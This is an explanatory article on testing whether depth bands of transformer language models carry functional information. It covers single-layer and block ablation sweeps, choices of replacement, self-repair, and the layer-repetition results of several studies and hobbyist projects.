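# Testing whether depth bands of a transformer carry functional information, using single-layer and random-block ablations

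## Layers, the residual stream and what an ablation can show

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. All layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has 32, 40 or 80 layers depending on model size. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

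The layers run in a fixed order, so an ability could sit at a particular depth. Researchers often conclude that one does, and locate it in a run of neighbouring layers called a depth band. A band is identified by its first layer and its width w, so the band that starts at layer 18 with w = 5 covers layers 18 to 22. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that running this band twice in Qwen3-8B, without retraining, raised accuracy on part of a standard knowledge test.

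Researchers usually check a claim about a band by ablation, which means disabling or replacing part of the model, running it again and measuring what changes. How to interpret that change depends on how a layer connects to the rest of the stack.

### A layer as an addition

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for the common modern design. The layer takes the incoming vector h, runs attention on a normalised copy of it and adds the result to h. Then it does the same with the feed-forward network. If g(h) stands for the two additions together, the layer turns h into

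h + g(h).

The first term reaches the next layer untouched, along what engineers call a skip connection. The second term is the layer's update.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token embedding (the vector that stands for the token before any layer has run) plus the updates of all the layers so far. The layers have no other channel between them. Each one reads from the stream and adds to it, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For a stack of three layers the final vector is

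h₃ = h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₁) + g₃(h₂).

Now take out layer 2. The stack computes

h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₃(h₁),

which differs from the original in two ways. The term g₂ has gone, and layer 3 now works on h₁, where it used to receive h₂, so its own update changes as well. An ablation measures both effects at once.

Csordás and his co-authors pulled them apart in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how far the update of every later layer moved from its original value. Skipping a layer in the first half disturbed later updates a good deal. Skipping one in the second half disturbed them little, and yet those late layers mattered just as much for the model's predictions. A layer can therefore be important to the answer although hardly anything after it builds on its work. (These measurements used ten maths word problems, so the pattern is more trustworthy than its exact shape.)

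The skip connection is also why a model can run with a layer missing. The stream has the same width at every depth, so layer 3 can accept the output of layer 1. More importantly, h₁ and h₂ differ by only one update, so h₁ still contains the embedding and every other update in h₂. In a network without skip connections, layer 3 would receive an input unlike those it was trained on.

### Deleting layers from image networks

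The idea comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each block computed f(y) + y, the same form as a transformer layer. After training, they deleted f from one block at a time, so that the block output y unchanged, and measured the error. For comparison, they deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no skip connections.

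Removing any single layer from VGG reduced its performance to chance. Removing a block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. Removing a block that downsamples, or reduces the image's resolution, did some damage, but only a modest amount. A larger network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

They explain this by counting paths. The signal can go through f or around it at every block, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these paths intact. VGG has no skip connections, so deleting any layer breaks its only path.

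Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the training signal travelled along routes between 5 and 17 blocks long, which make up only 0.45% of all routes. Short routes are also more likely to survive when blocks are deleted. If d of n blocks are deleted, the share of routes of length x that remains is C(n−d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about a third of the five-block routes but only 1.5% of the 17-block routes.

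The damage accumulated as more blocks were deleted. The paper describes the drop in performance as slight for up to ten deleted blocks and severe for twenty, but "slight" understates it, since error was around 20% after ten deletions, compared with about 6% for the intact network. A block whose removal changes nothing may therefore still contribute, with its effect visible only when neighbouring blocks are also removed. So finding that each layer in a depth band can be deleted on its own without harm does not show that the whole band is dispensable.

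In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on a language model, Pythia 6.9B, and found that it too tolerated the loss of any single layer except the first.

### Bypass, removal and retention

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares the middle layers of a transformer to painters on an assembly line. A canvas moves down the line, and each painter adds a few strokes or passes it on unchanged.

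Bypassing a layer sets its contribution g(h) to zero, so the residual stream h passes to the next layer unchanged. This is one form of ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists others, which overwrite part of the model's internal values with their average over many texts, or with the values from a run on a different text.

Bypassing a part of a network sets its contribution to zero, which is not a neutral value. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network can come to rely on a roughly constant contribution from one of its parts. If later layers have adapted to that constant, bypassing the part harms the network's output and makes the part seem informative, even if it carries no information about the input. Replacing the part's output with its average avoids this mistake because it keeps the constant.

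A removal test ablates a layer or band, leaves the rest alone and measures the damage. If each layer is a painter in a line, this is like sending painters 8 to 12 home and comparing the finished pictures with the usual ones. A retention test keeps only one layer or band of whatever is being studied and measures what survives. It is often used to study a change to a model, because a few layers running alone would rarely produce anything worth measuring (Sun and colleagues found that skipping even one early layer of Llama2-7B was catastrophic). Suppose all the painters have taken a course in painting birds. The workshop keeps the trained painters at positions 8 to 12 and replaces the rest with painters who never took the course. If the birds still come out well, training those five painters was enough.

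Removal tests give evidence about necessity and retention tests about sufficiency, two ideas from logic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In real models, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree.

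Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, either of two layers can supply a fact the model needs. Each layer is sufficient, but neither looks necessary because removing just one has no effect. In the second, the model needs both layers, so removing either breaks the behaviour and keeping only one does not preserve it. The first arrangement occurs in practice, where researchers have found attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that compensate when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a removal test would detect only the remaining 30%.

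Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. In another of their toy examples, an early attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses both words to predict "Prize". Pasting the neuron's value from this run into a run on unrelated words restores the prediction "Prize", so the neuron looks sufficient by itself. But the head's copying helped produce the pasted value. What a band can do "alone" always depends on what the experimenter let it receive from the layers below.

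Some current models do not follow h + g(h) exactly, so bypassing a layer has to be redefined for them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) write out the update for this design, in which a learned matrix mixes the streams at every layer and the layer's output is added to the result. Setting that output to zero leaves the mixing in place, so the experimenter has to decide whether to remove the mixing too. The decision may matter little in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that the mixing leaves each stream almost unchanged. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger change, which replaces the running total with a weighted sum of earlier outputs whose weights vary from token to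 token. Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

### Loss, perplexity and task accuracy

Three measures of damage recur in this research. The first is loss, which measures how poorly a language model predicts real text. At each position, the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is −ln p. This is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The model's loss on a text is the average over many positions.

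Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Because the relationship is exponential, large damage looks much greater in perplexity than in loss. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 10%, whereas adding 5 multiplies it by 148, and badly damaged models can reach perplexities in the millions.

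Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a test. It is closer than loss to what people mean by an ability, but guessing sets a floor on it. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a model that drops from 70% to 25% is doing no better than chance. Sun and colleagues account for this by rescaling each test so that 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the intact model's score. Accuracy also misses smaller changes. If an ablation leaves the correct answer only slightly more likely than the others, accuracy stays the same but the loss changes.

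The measures can disagree about which layers are expendable. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compared two rules for choosing eight layers to remove, and the two selections had no layer in common. One rule seemed better at preserving task performance and the other at preserving general fluency, as measured by perplexity.

### Three claims about a band

In an invented example, a 32-layer model answers 60% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, but only 30% with layers 10 to 14 bypassed. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions from this, each stronger than the last.

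The weakest claim is that the band carries information the model uses. The drop in score supports this, although the ablation may have caused the drop by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Replacing the band's updates with their averages would help to test that. The drop does not show that arithmetic happens only in layers 10 to 14. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) says that an ablation of this kind shows the effect of the chosen intervention, "not yet a unique localisation". An unchanged score would not have refuted the weakest claim either, since other layers could have compensated for the loss and hidden the band's contribution.

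A stronger claim is that the band carries more than other bands of its width. The fall from 60% to 30% is not evidence for this, because bypassing any five neighbouring layers might have done the same. Testing the claim requires a random-block baseline, which bypasses randomly placed bands of five layers. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing 18 chosen layers from a Qwen model raised its perplexity to 268,337, but removing 18 random layers raised it to about 1.7 million on average, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the chosen layers were unusually important. The baseline also needs more than one random draw, because results can vary widely. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, three random removals from Mistral-7B gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7.

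The strongest conclusion is that the band is specialised for arithmetic, meaning that it matters more for arithmetic than for other tasks. Even if ablating the band hurts arithmetic clearly more than ablating random bands does, this does not show specialisation, because every task may need the band. To test for it, the researcher has to run the same ablation on other tasks and compare the damage.

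Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that components can be important for a task without being specific to it. They studied circuits, which are sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks scattered through a model, so their numbers do not apply directly to depth bands. For each of six tasks in several models, they found the components that mattered most. For most tasks, ablating that set did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. They then compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating another task's circuit. With one method of finding circuits, ablating the task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

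Li and Subramani did find specialisation when they built circuits from single neurons, where the gap grew to between 27 and 29 points. Among larger components, only addition showed clear specialisation. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

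## Removing one layer at a time

The simplest removal test takes out each layer in turn. The full series, called a sweep, produces a profile, which is one number per layer plotted against depth. Claims that a particular layer is special often start from such a plot.

### How a sweep works

The experimenter first fixes the text and the score. Suppose the score is loss, averaged over a million tokens, and the intact model scores 2.00. The experimenter bypasses the first layer, runs the model on the same text and gets, say, 7.50. Then the first layer goes back in, the second comes out, and so on through all L layers. The entry for layer i is

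Δᵢ = loss with layer i ablated − loss of the intact model,

so the first layer scores 5.50, and a layer whose removal gives a loss of 2.03 scores 0.03. A 32-layer model needs 33 runs and no training. The text must stay the same throughout, because passages differ in difficulty by far more than 0.03. (Many papers number layers from 0, so their "layer 0" is the first.)

Sweeps can also use scores other than loss. Some record how often the ablated model's top prediction matches the intact model's. Others use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities move apart. Neither score uses the correct answer, so both also register changes that don't make the predictions worse.

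### What sweeps have found

Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Pythia 6.9B and measured perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Only the first layer proved crucial. They describe the perplexity increase from removing any other layer as nearly imperceptible.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four Pythia and four GPT-2 models, using a million tokens of the Pile. They deleted each layer in turn and, in a separate test, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Without it, the models spread their probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models were largely robust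 to that swap. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, so some of the computation there seems not to depend on strict order.

Lad and colleagues explain that the first layer is important because it acts as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward network run in parallel, so the first feed-forward network processes only the current token. Removing the first layer gives every later layer raw embeddings, which none of them received in training.

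The GPT-2 models were also more robust to losing a layer than the Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and may encourage redundancy, and because its layers are smaller. GPT-2 XL spreads 1.5 billion parameters over 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers. Removing one layer therefore removes about twice as much of the Pythia model, so the heights of two models' profiles are not directly comparable.

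Later sweeps confirm the first layer's importance, but their results differ for the rest. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* tested 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B and found 21 whose individual removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. Removing layer 12 had the smallest effect, an increase of 0.22. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed single layers from Qwen3-8B and saw perplexity rise by 2.5% without layer 17 and by 9.6% without layer 7. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which includes sweeps of two 80-layer models with 70 billion parameters or more, reports perplexities above 10,000 after removal at the start of the stack. In two further models, which differed in where they normalise the stream, the damage past the first layer grew with depth, so the flat profile of Pythia 6.9B does not hold for all models.

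### What stands in for the missing layer

The choice of what replaces a removed layer affects the profile. Zero ablation of a whole layer normally means bypassing it, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Setting the layer's entire output to zero, including the residual stream, would erase the work of every earlier layer. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation over mean ablation so that their layer deletions would be consistent with their layer swaps.

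Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement can do damage. The first is deletion, in which the model loses information that the part had computed about this input. Only this damage measures what the part contributed. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the replacement gives later layers false information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

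Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the part's output with the constant that does the least harm. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the output on every input, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. Zero ablation gives g(0), and mean ablation gives g at the mean. Resample ablation inserts the part's output from a randomly chosen other text, so its expected loss is an average of g over many values. None of these losses can be lower than g(a*). Like the other replacements, a* carries no information about the input, so any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing.

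Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, about nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect was spoofing. The test covered one task and parts smaller than a layer, so the fractions may differ for whole layers. Spoofing matters most for the tall bars in a profile, since it cannot have inflated a bar that is close to zero.

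Mean ablation is also confounded by the choice of texts used to compute the mean. Suppose a layer adds a signal to the residual stream that marks every arithmetic problem as arithmetic. Replacing the layer's output with its mean over arithmetic problems preserves that signal, so the layer looks less important than it is, whereas a mean over general text removes most of the signal. Li and Subramani, for example, averaged over altered versions of the target task's inputs.

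Averaging the *weights* of the two neighbouring layers is a different intervention, because it fills the slot with a working layer that nobody trained. Neurons in a feed-forward network have no fixed order, so the hundredth neuron of layer 10 may be unrelated to the hundredth neuron of layer 12, yet averaging combines their weights. Garcia found that weight averaging can fail by orders of magnitude in KL divergence even when the layers can replace each other with little change to the output. A large effect may therefore mean that the layer was important, or only that the averaging was destructive.

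### Neighbour-averaged weights in SmolLM2

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, used this replacement to map SmolLM2-135M, a small open model with 30 layers. He replaced the weights W of each layer l by

(Wₗ₋₁ + Wₗ₊₁) / 2

and measured perplexity on ten English sentences, where the intact model scores 22.60. The effects ran from −0.6% for layer 17 to +63,419% for layer 11, which the paper labels "Model brain".

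Percentage change in perplexity exaggerates differences between the highest-scoring layers. Layer 11's score is more than six times layer 10's +9,871%, but the corresponding increases in loss are about 6.5 and 4.6. The paper also describes layer 11 as roughly a million times more important than layer 17, but layer 17's score is negative, so the ratio is meaningless.

In a separate experiment on thirteen of the layers, Wietrzykowski added random noise to the weights. The noise had half the standard deviation of the weights. The table compares the two interventions, with his noise results converted to percentage changes from the baseline.

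| Layer | Label in the paper | Neighbours' average | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Embedding boundary | 0.0% | +71% |
| 1 | Input parser | +2,737% | +142% |
| 8 | Core reasoning | +2,396% | +158% |
| 10 | Deep reasoning | +9,871% | +160% |
| 11 | Model brain | +63,419% | +19,030% |
| 14 | Anti-layer | +5.0% | −14% |
| 17 | Anti-layer | −0.6% | −18% |
| 24 | Output core | +115% | +19% |
| 29 | LN head boundary | 0.0% | +5,604% |

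Layer 0 is the oddest entry, because other sweeps found the first layer indispensable. The formula averages a layer's two neighbours, but layer 0 has no layer before it and layer 29 has none after it. Both score exactly 0.0%, as an unaltered model would. The paper does not comment on this, but most likely the code left both layers unchanged. The noise results support this explanation, because noise did more damage in layer 29 than in any other tested layer except layer 11. The paper still classes both layers as redundant. When Wietrzykowski scaled the weights of all nine "redundant" layers to zero, perplexity reached 15.5 million, which is unsurprising if the nine include the first and last layers.

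Another result in the paper casts doubt on the averaging itself. Wietrzykowski subtracted each layer's weights from the next layer's and found that successive differences had a correlation close to −0.50 for all seven weight matrices in a layer. He interprets this as an oscillation in which each layer partly undoes the one before, but unrelated weights would give the same correlation. If neighbouring layers' weights are independent with equal variance σ², two successive differences both include the middle layer, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². Each difference has variance 2σ², which makes the correlation −1/2. The average of two such layers resembles neither, and its weights are only about 71% as large.

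A layer's score depends as much on its neighbours as on the layer itself. Blending layers 9 and 11 into layer 10 raised perplexity a hundredfold, whereas noise in layer 10 raised it only 2.6-fold. Wietrzykowski suggests that averaging cancels complementary directions in adjacent layers, which would make even minor layers look sensitive.

Layer 11 stands out under both interventions, so it is reasonable to conclude that SmolLM2-135M's next-token predictions depend heavily on that layer's exact weights. A bypass sweep on a few thousand texts would check this further with little compute. The experiment measured only perplexity on ten factual, definitional and descriptive sentences and included no reasoning task, so it does not support the word "brain" or the "reasoning" labels. A claim about reasoning would need a comparison between tasks. The evidence for "anti-layers", which supposedly make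 the model worse, is also weak. Replacing layer 14 with the average raised perplexity by 5%, and noise lowered perplexity in layer 5 too, which the paper does not count as an anti-layer. Ten sentences are probably too few to measure effects this small, and the lowest of 28 noisy scores will tend to look special by chance.

### Later layers receive unfamiliar input

Even a sweep with a clean bypass and plenty of text does not measure a layer's role directly, because the later layers respond to the removal. One reason is that the removal changes their input in ways training never covered. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation can produce internal values that no real text would produce, and that the model may react to them erratically.

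They traced one such reaction to normalisation. Before converting the final vector into scores for each token, called logits, the model divides it by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a part usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains in the vector grows by S/S′. If the removed part contributed d to the correct token's logit z, and nothing else changes, the logit moves by

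(S/S′ − 1)·z − (S/S′)·d.

If z = 15, d = 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 rather than the 0.5 the part had been contributing, even though no other part of the model has compensated.

They examined the tokens on which one attention head of Pythia-160M mattered most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat that figure as a rough indication. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length the most, or freezing the normalisation factor during the ablation. A whole layer writes more into the stream than one head does, so removing it could shift the factor further.

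Unfamiliar input can thus hide damage as well as cause it. It also does not explain all the interactions between layers. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), the interactions between removed groups of layers persisted when mean updates replaced those layers.

### Later layers compensate

The other reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the model change their output in a way that offsets the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated a layer's attention or feed-forward part by replacing its output with its output from other prompts.

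They compared two quantities. The direct effect is what a part's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect, which a sweep measures, is the change in that logit when the part is removed and the later layers run on the changed input. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a part should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

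McGrath and colleagues found that later layers respond to an ablation in two ways. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. At middle depths, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to cope with missing parts.

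Rushing and Nanda found that models self-repair after single attention heads are ablated, on ordinary text and in several model families, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A negative score in a sweep is therefore weak evidence that a layer was hurting the model's predictions.

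More recent work questions whether anything is being repaired. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, so that ablation only releases their opposition. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge, and found in each model one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Then they varied that signal gradually. At a dose λ of 1 it had its normal strength, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it indicated the opposite answer. Emergency backups would stay constant until the signal had largely gone and then switch on. Instead, the contribution of most later units followed a straight line,

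contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each unit. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning that they worked against the signal and eased off as it weakened.

On this scale, the dose from zero ablation varies between statements. Setting a neuron to zero on the true version of a statement gives a dose of 2m/D, where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the true and false versions, and D is the false value minus the true one. Mean ablation and resampling have the same problem. The experiment tested single units, not layers, on one task at one token position. It is good evidence against an emergency mechanism in that setting, but it does not show that all self-repair works this way.

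Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's update. When they weakened a layer's update in the residual stream, the next layer opposed it less. When they removed the update completely, as a bypass does, some next layers began to write in the same direction as the missing update, most strongly early in the stack. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the opposing pattern, so later layers may respond to a bypass differently in GPT-2 than in Llama.

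The amount of compensation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took six Pythia models and ablated attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit gap between the right and the wrong name. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the full 0.5 and ended with a gap about 0.05 larger than before the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap remained about 0.38 smaller. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the retrieved name. After the ablation they suppressed it less, which restored more of the gap in the small model because these heads were stronger there.

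This seems to conflict with Lad and colleagues, who found that models with more layers tolerate the loss of one better. But they removed one layer at a time, which is a smaller share of a deeper model, whereas Gupta and colleagues equalised the damage. If Gupta and colleagues' result extends to whole layers, single-layer sweeps understate each layer's contribution more in small models than in large ones.

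A layer whose removal has little effect may be a backup that contributes little until another part fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring each part in the intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant parts. It proposes removing a primary set of parts first, then ranking the others by how much their ablation effects have grown.

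## Removing or repeating a run of neighbouring layers

Neighbouring layers can compensate for one another, so removing one layer at a time may not reveal what they do together. A block sweep removes every possible run of neighbouring layers, one run per test. Some researchers instead repeat each run, passing the residual stream through the same layers a second time before it continues to the next layer.

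### Reading the triangular map

Researchers usually name a block by its first layer i and the layer j just after its last, so (18, 23) covers layers 18 to 22. Each block gets one score, the change in accuracy or loss relative to the intact model. The scores go into a grid with i on one axis and j on the other, and they fill only a triangular half of it because j must be larger than i. A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 blocks, which is 666 for 36 layers and 3,240 for 80, and each block needs its own run of the test.

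Each cell along the triangle's long edge represents a single layer, so this edge shows the results of a single-layer sweep. Blocks contain more layers with distance from the edge, and the cell in the far corner covers every layer.

An indispensable layer x produces a rectangle of bad scores on the heatmap, because every block with i ≤ x < j contains it. A boundary between two groups of layers produces almost the same rectangle, but in that case the cell for layer x alone is harmless and only the wider blocks that span it do damage. Smooth patches of colour are weak evidence that layers form a unit, because adjacent cells share nearly all their layers. Blocks (18, 23) and (18, 24), for example, differ by one layer and would usually score alike even if neither formed a unit.

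### From skipping the middle to cutting the deep end

Early studies covered only parts of this map. Sun and colleagues removed a block of layers centred on the middle of the stack and widened it step by step. In Llama2-7B and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model, scores declined gradually as more layers were removed. Scores for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 followed a similar curve when plotted against the share of layers removed.

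They then filled the gap with copies of the centre layer to keep the stack the same length. This did far more harm than leaving the gap empty, and scores soon fell to chance. The copies seem to have pushed the residual stream away from the values that later layers were trained to process. Running the original middle layers in a random order did less harm than removing them. Middle layers can evidently process each other's output, but they perform different functions.

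Researchers who wanted smaller models concentrated on the deeper layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* describes ShortGPT, by Men and colleagues, as a method that drops layers whose output closely resembles their input. Gromov and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole blocks. According to a summary by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, they find the block across which the stream changes direction least, delete it, and fine-tune the remaining model to repair the damage. The change was smallest in the deep layers, which suggested the simpler rule of cutting from that end. Some open models lost little performance until as many as half of their layers were removed. However, fine-tuning may have trained the remaining layers to perform some of the deleted layers' functions, so this result doesn't show the effect of removal alone.

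### The map of Qwen3-8B

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* tests every run of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, once with the run removed and once with it repeated. Each modified model is evaluated on a six-subject subset of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question.

Removing or repeating a block that includes layers from both before and after layer 6 makes accuracy collapse, while removing blocks past layer 25 is roughly harmless. The band from the opening example, layers 18 to 22, lies between these two boundaries, and repeating it helped the most.

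A second measurement gave the same boundaries. The researchers turned the stream after each layer into next-token probabilities and compared every pair of layers by KL divergence. Layers on the same side of a boundary gave similar distributions. This fits the simple explanation that removing or repeating a block does little harm if the stream leaving it resembles the stream entering it. The agreement is only a correlation, in one model on one test. Other data give the boundaries some support, since the most successful edits to Qwen3-8B in a separate search on maths questions also tended to avoid the regions around layers 6 and 25.

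The gain from repeating layers 18 to 22 is harder to interpret. A repeat test measures whether a second pass through some layers improves the result, not whether those layers are necessary or sufficient. A block could be essential on the first pass and useless or harmful on the second.

### Do only blocks of about seven layers work?

Interest in repeating layers goes back to a hobby project. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes a sweep of Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, on two gaming graphics cards. He had 3,240 repeats to score, so he needed very short tests. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without any working. In the other, taken from EQ-Bench, the model rated how strongly people in a described scene would feel certain emotions. Repeating layers 45 to 51 gave the best combined score.

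Ng applied this repeat to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted the result to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six other tests. The modified model took first place. Five of the six scores improved, and the average rose 2.6%, from about 43.6 to 44.75. Since he had not used these tests in the search, the improvement is good evidence that the repeat helped the model a little.

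Because repeating single layers had almost never helped, Ng proposed that the middle of the stack consists of circuits, each a fixed series of steps that works only as a whole. Posting on the forum Hacker News as dnhkng (2026), he stated this as a rule in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*: "Only circuit-sized blocks of ~7 layers work". He thought a map of another model, GLM-4.7, showed the edges of such a circuit. Blocks that began at layer 35 raised the maths score only if they ended within a narrow range of layers, and the emotion test had no matching patch.

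In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) found that repeating a single layer can improve a model's score, although he had argued for circuits on the grounds that single layers don't work. He took 397 promising configurations of the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B from several searches and scored them again on 120 maths questions and 139 emotion scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotion score by 0.0945. Repeating layers 26 to 33 raised it by 0.1009, so the seven extra layers added almost nothing. Ng interprets this as a small core circuit with some useful context around it.

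Sweeps by other hobbyists also conflict with the rule. The technology blog Austin's Nerdy Things found that repeating layer 21 alone in Qwen3-4B improved a combined score by 11.9%. The best configuration repeated 22 layers and improved the score by 14.0%. *RYS on small language models* applied the same set of tests to four Qwen3 models, and the chosen blocks added three layers to each of the three smaller models and eight to the largest.

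| Model | Layers in stack | Best repeated block | Width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 80 | 45–51 | 7 | Ng |
| Qwen3.5-27B, small tests | 64 | 24–34 | 11 | Ng |
| Qwen3.5-27B, larger tests | 64 | 26–33 | 8 | Ng |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 36 | 18–22 | 5 | *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* |
| Qwen3-8B, three short tests | 36 | 16–18 | 3 | *RYS on small language models* |
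| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 14–35 | 22 | Austin's Nerdy Things |

The two blocks for Qwen3-8B share only layer 18. If the model contained a single reasoning circuit with clear boundaries, the two searches should have agreed more closely, although they used different tests.

Training history also matters. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) studied models that start shallow and grow during training by duplicating their middle layers. Repeating a middle block of the finished model, without further training, improved accuracy by up to a factor of two on some simple reasoning tasks, such as tracking a variable's value. Growing the model in blocks of four also left a pattern that recurred every four layers, so a stack can contain blocks of a definite width because of how it was grown. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues ran layers two or three times in an ordinary Llama2-7B,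 performance never matched that of the unmodified model.

### What the best block in a search shows

A search over hundreds of blocks will find a winner even if none of them helps. Suppose that no repeat has any real effect on a 36-layer model, and that each accuracy score carries a random error of about one percentage point. The best of 666 blocks would still show a gain of around three points. (Overlapping blocks share some of their error, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

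For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layers 24 to 34 gave the largest combined gain of any single block, 0.210, on the original 16 maths questions and 16 emotion scenarios. On the larger sets, the highest score among the configurations with the best trade-off between size and performance was 0.129, from a smaller block. Layers 24 to 34 were not among those configurations, so their gain must have shrunk by more than a third, though part of the drop could come from the new mix of questions. The small tests also missed a good candidate, layer 33. No single-layer repeat improved the emotion score by more than 0.013 in the first round, but repeating layer 33 later improved it by seven times as much.

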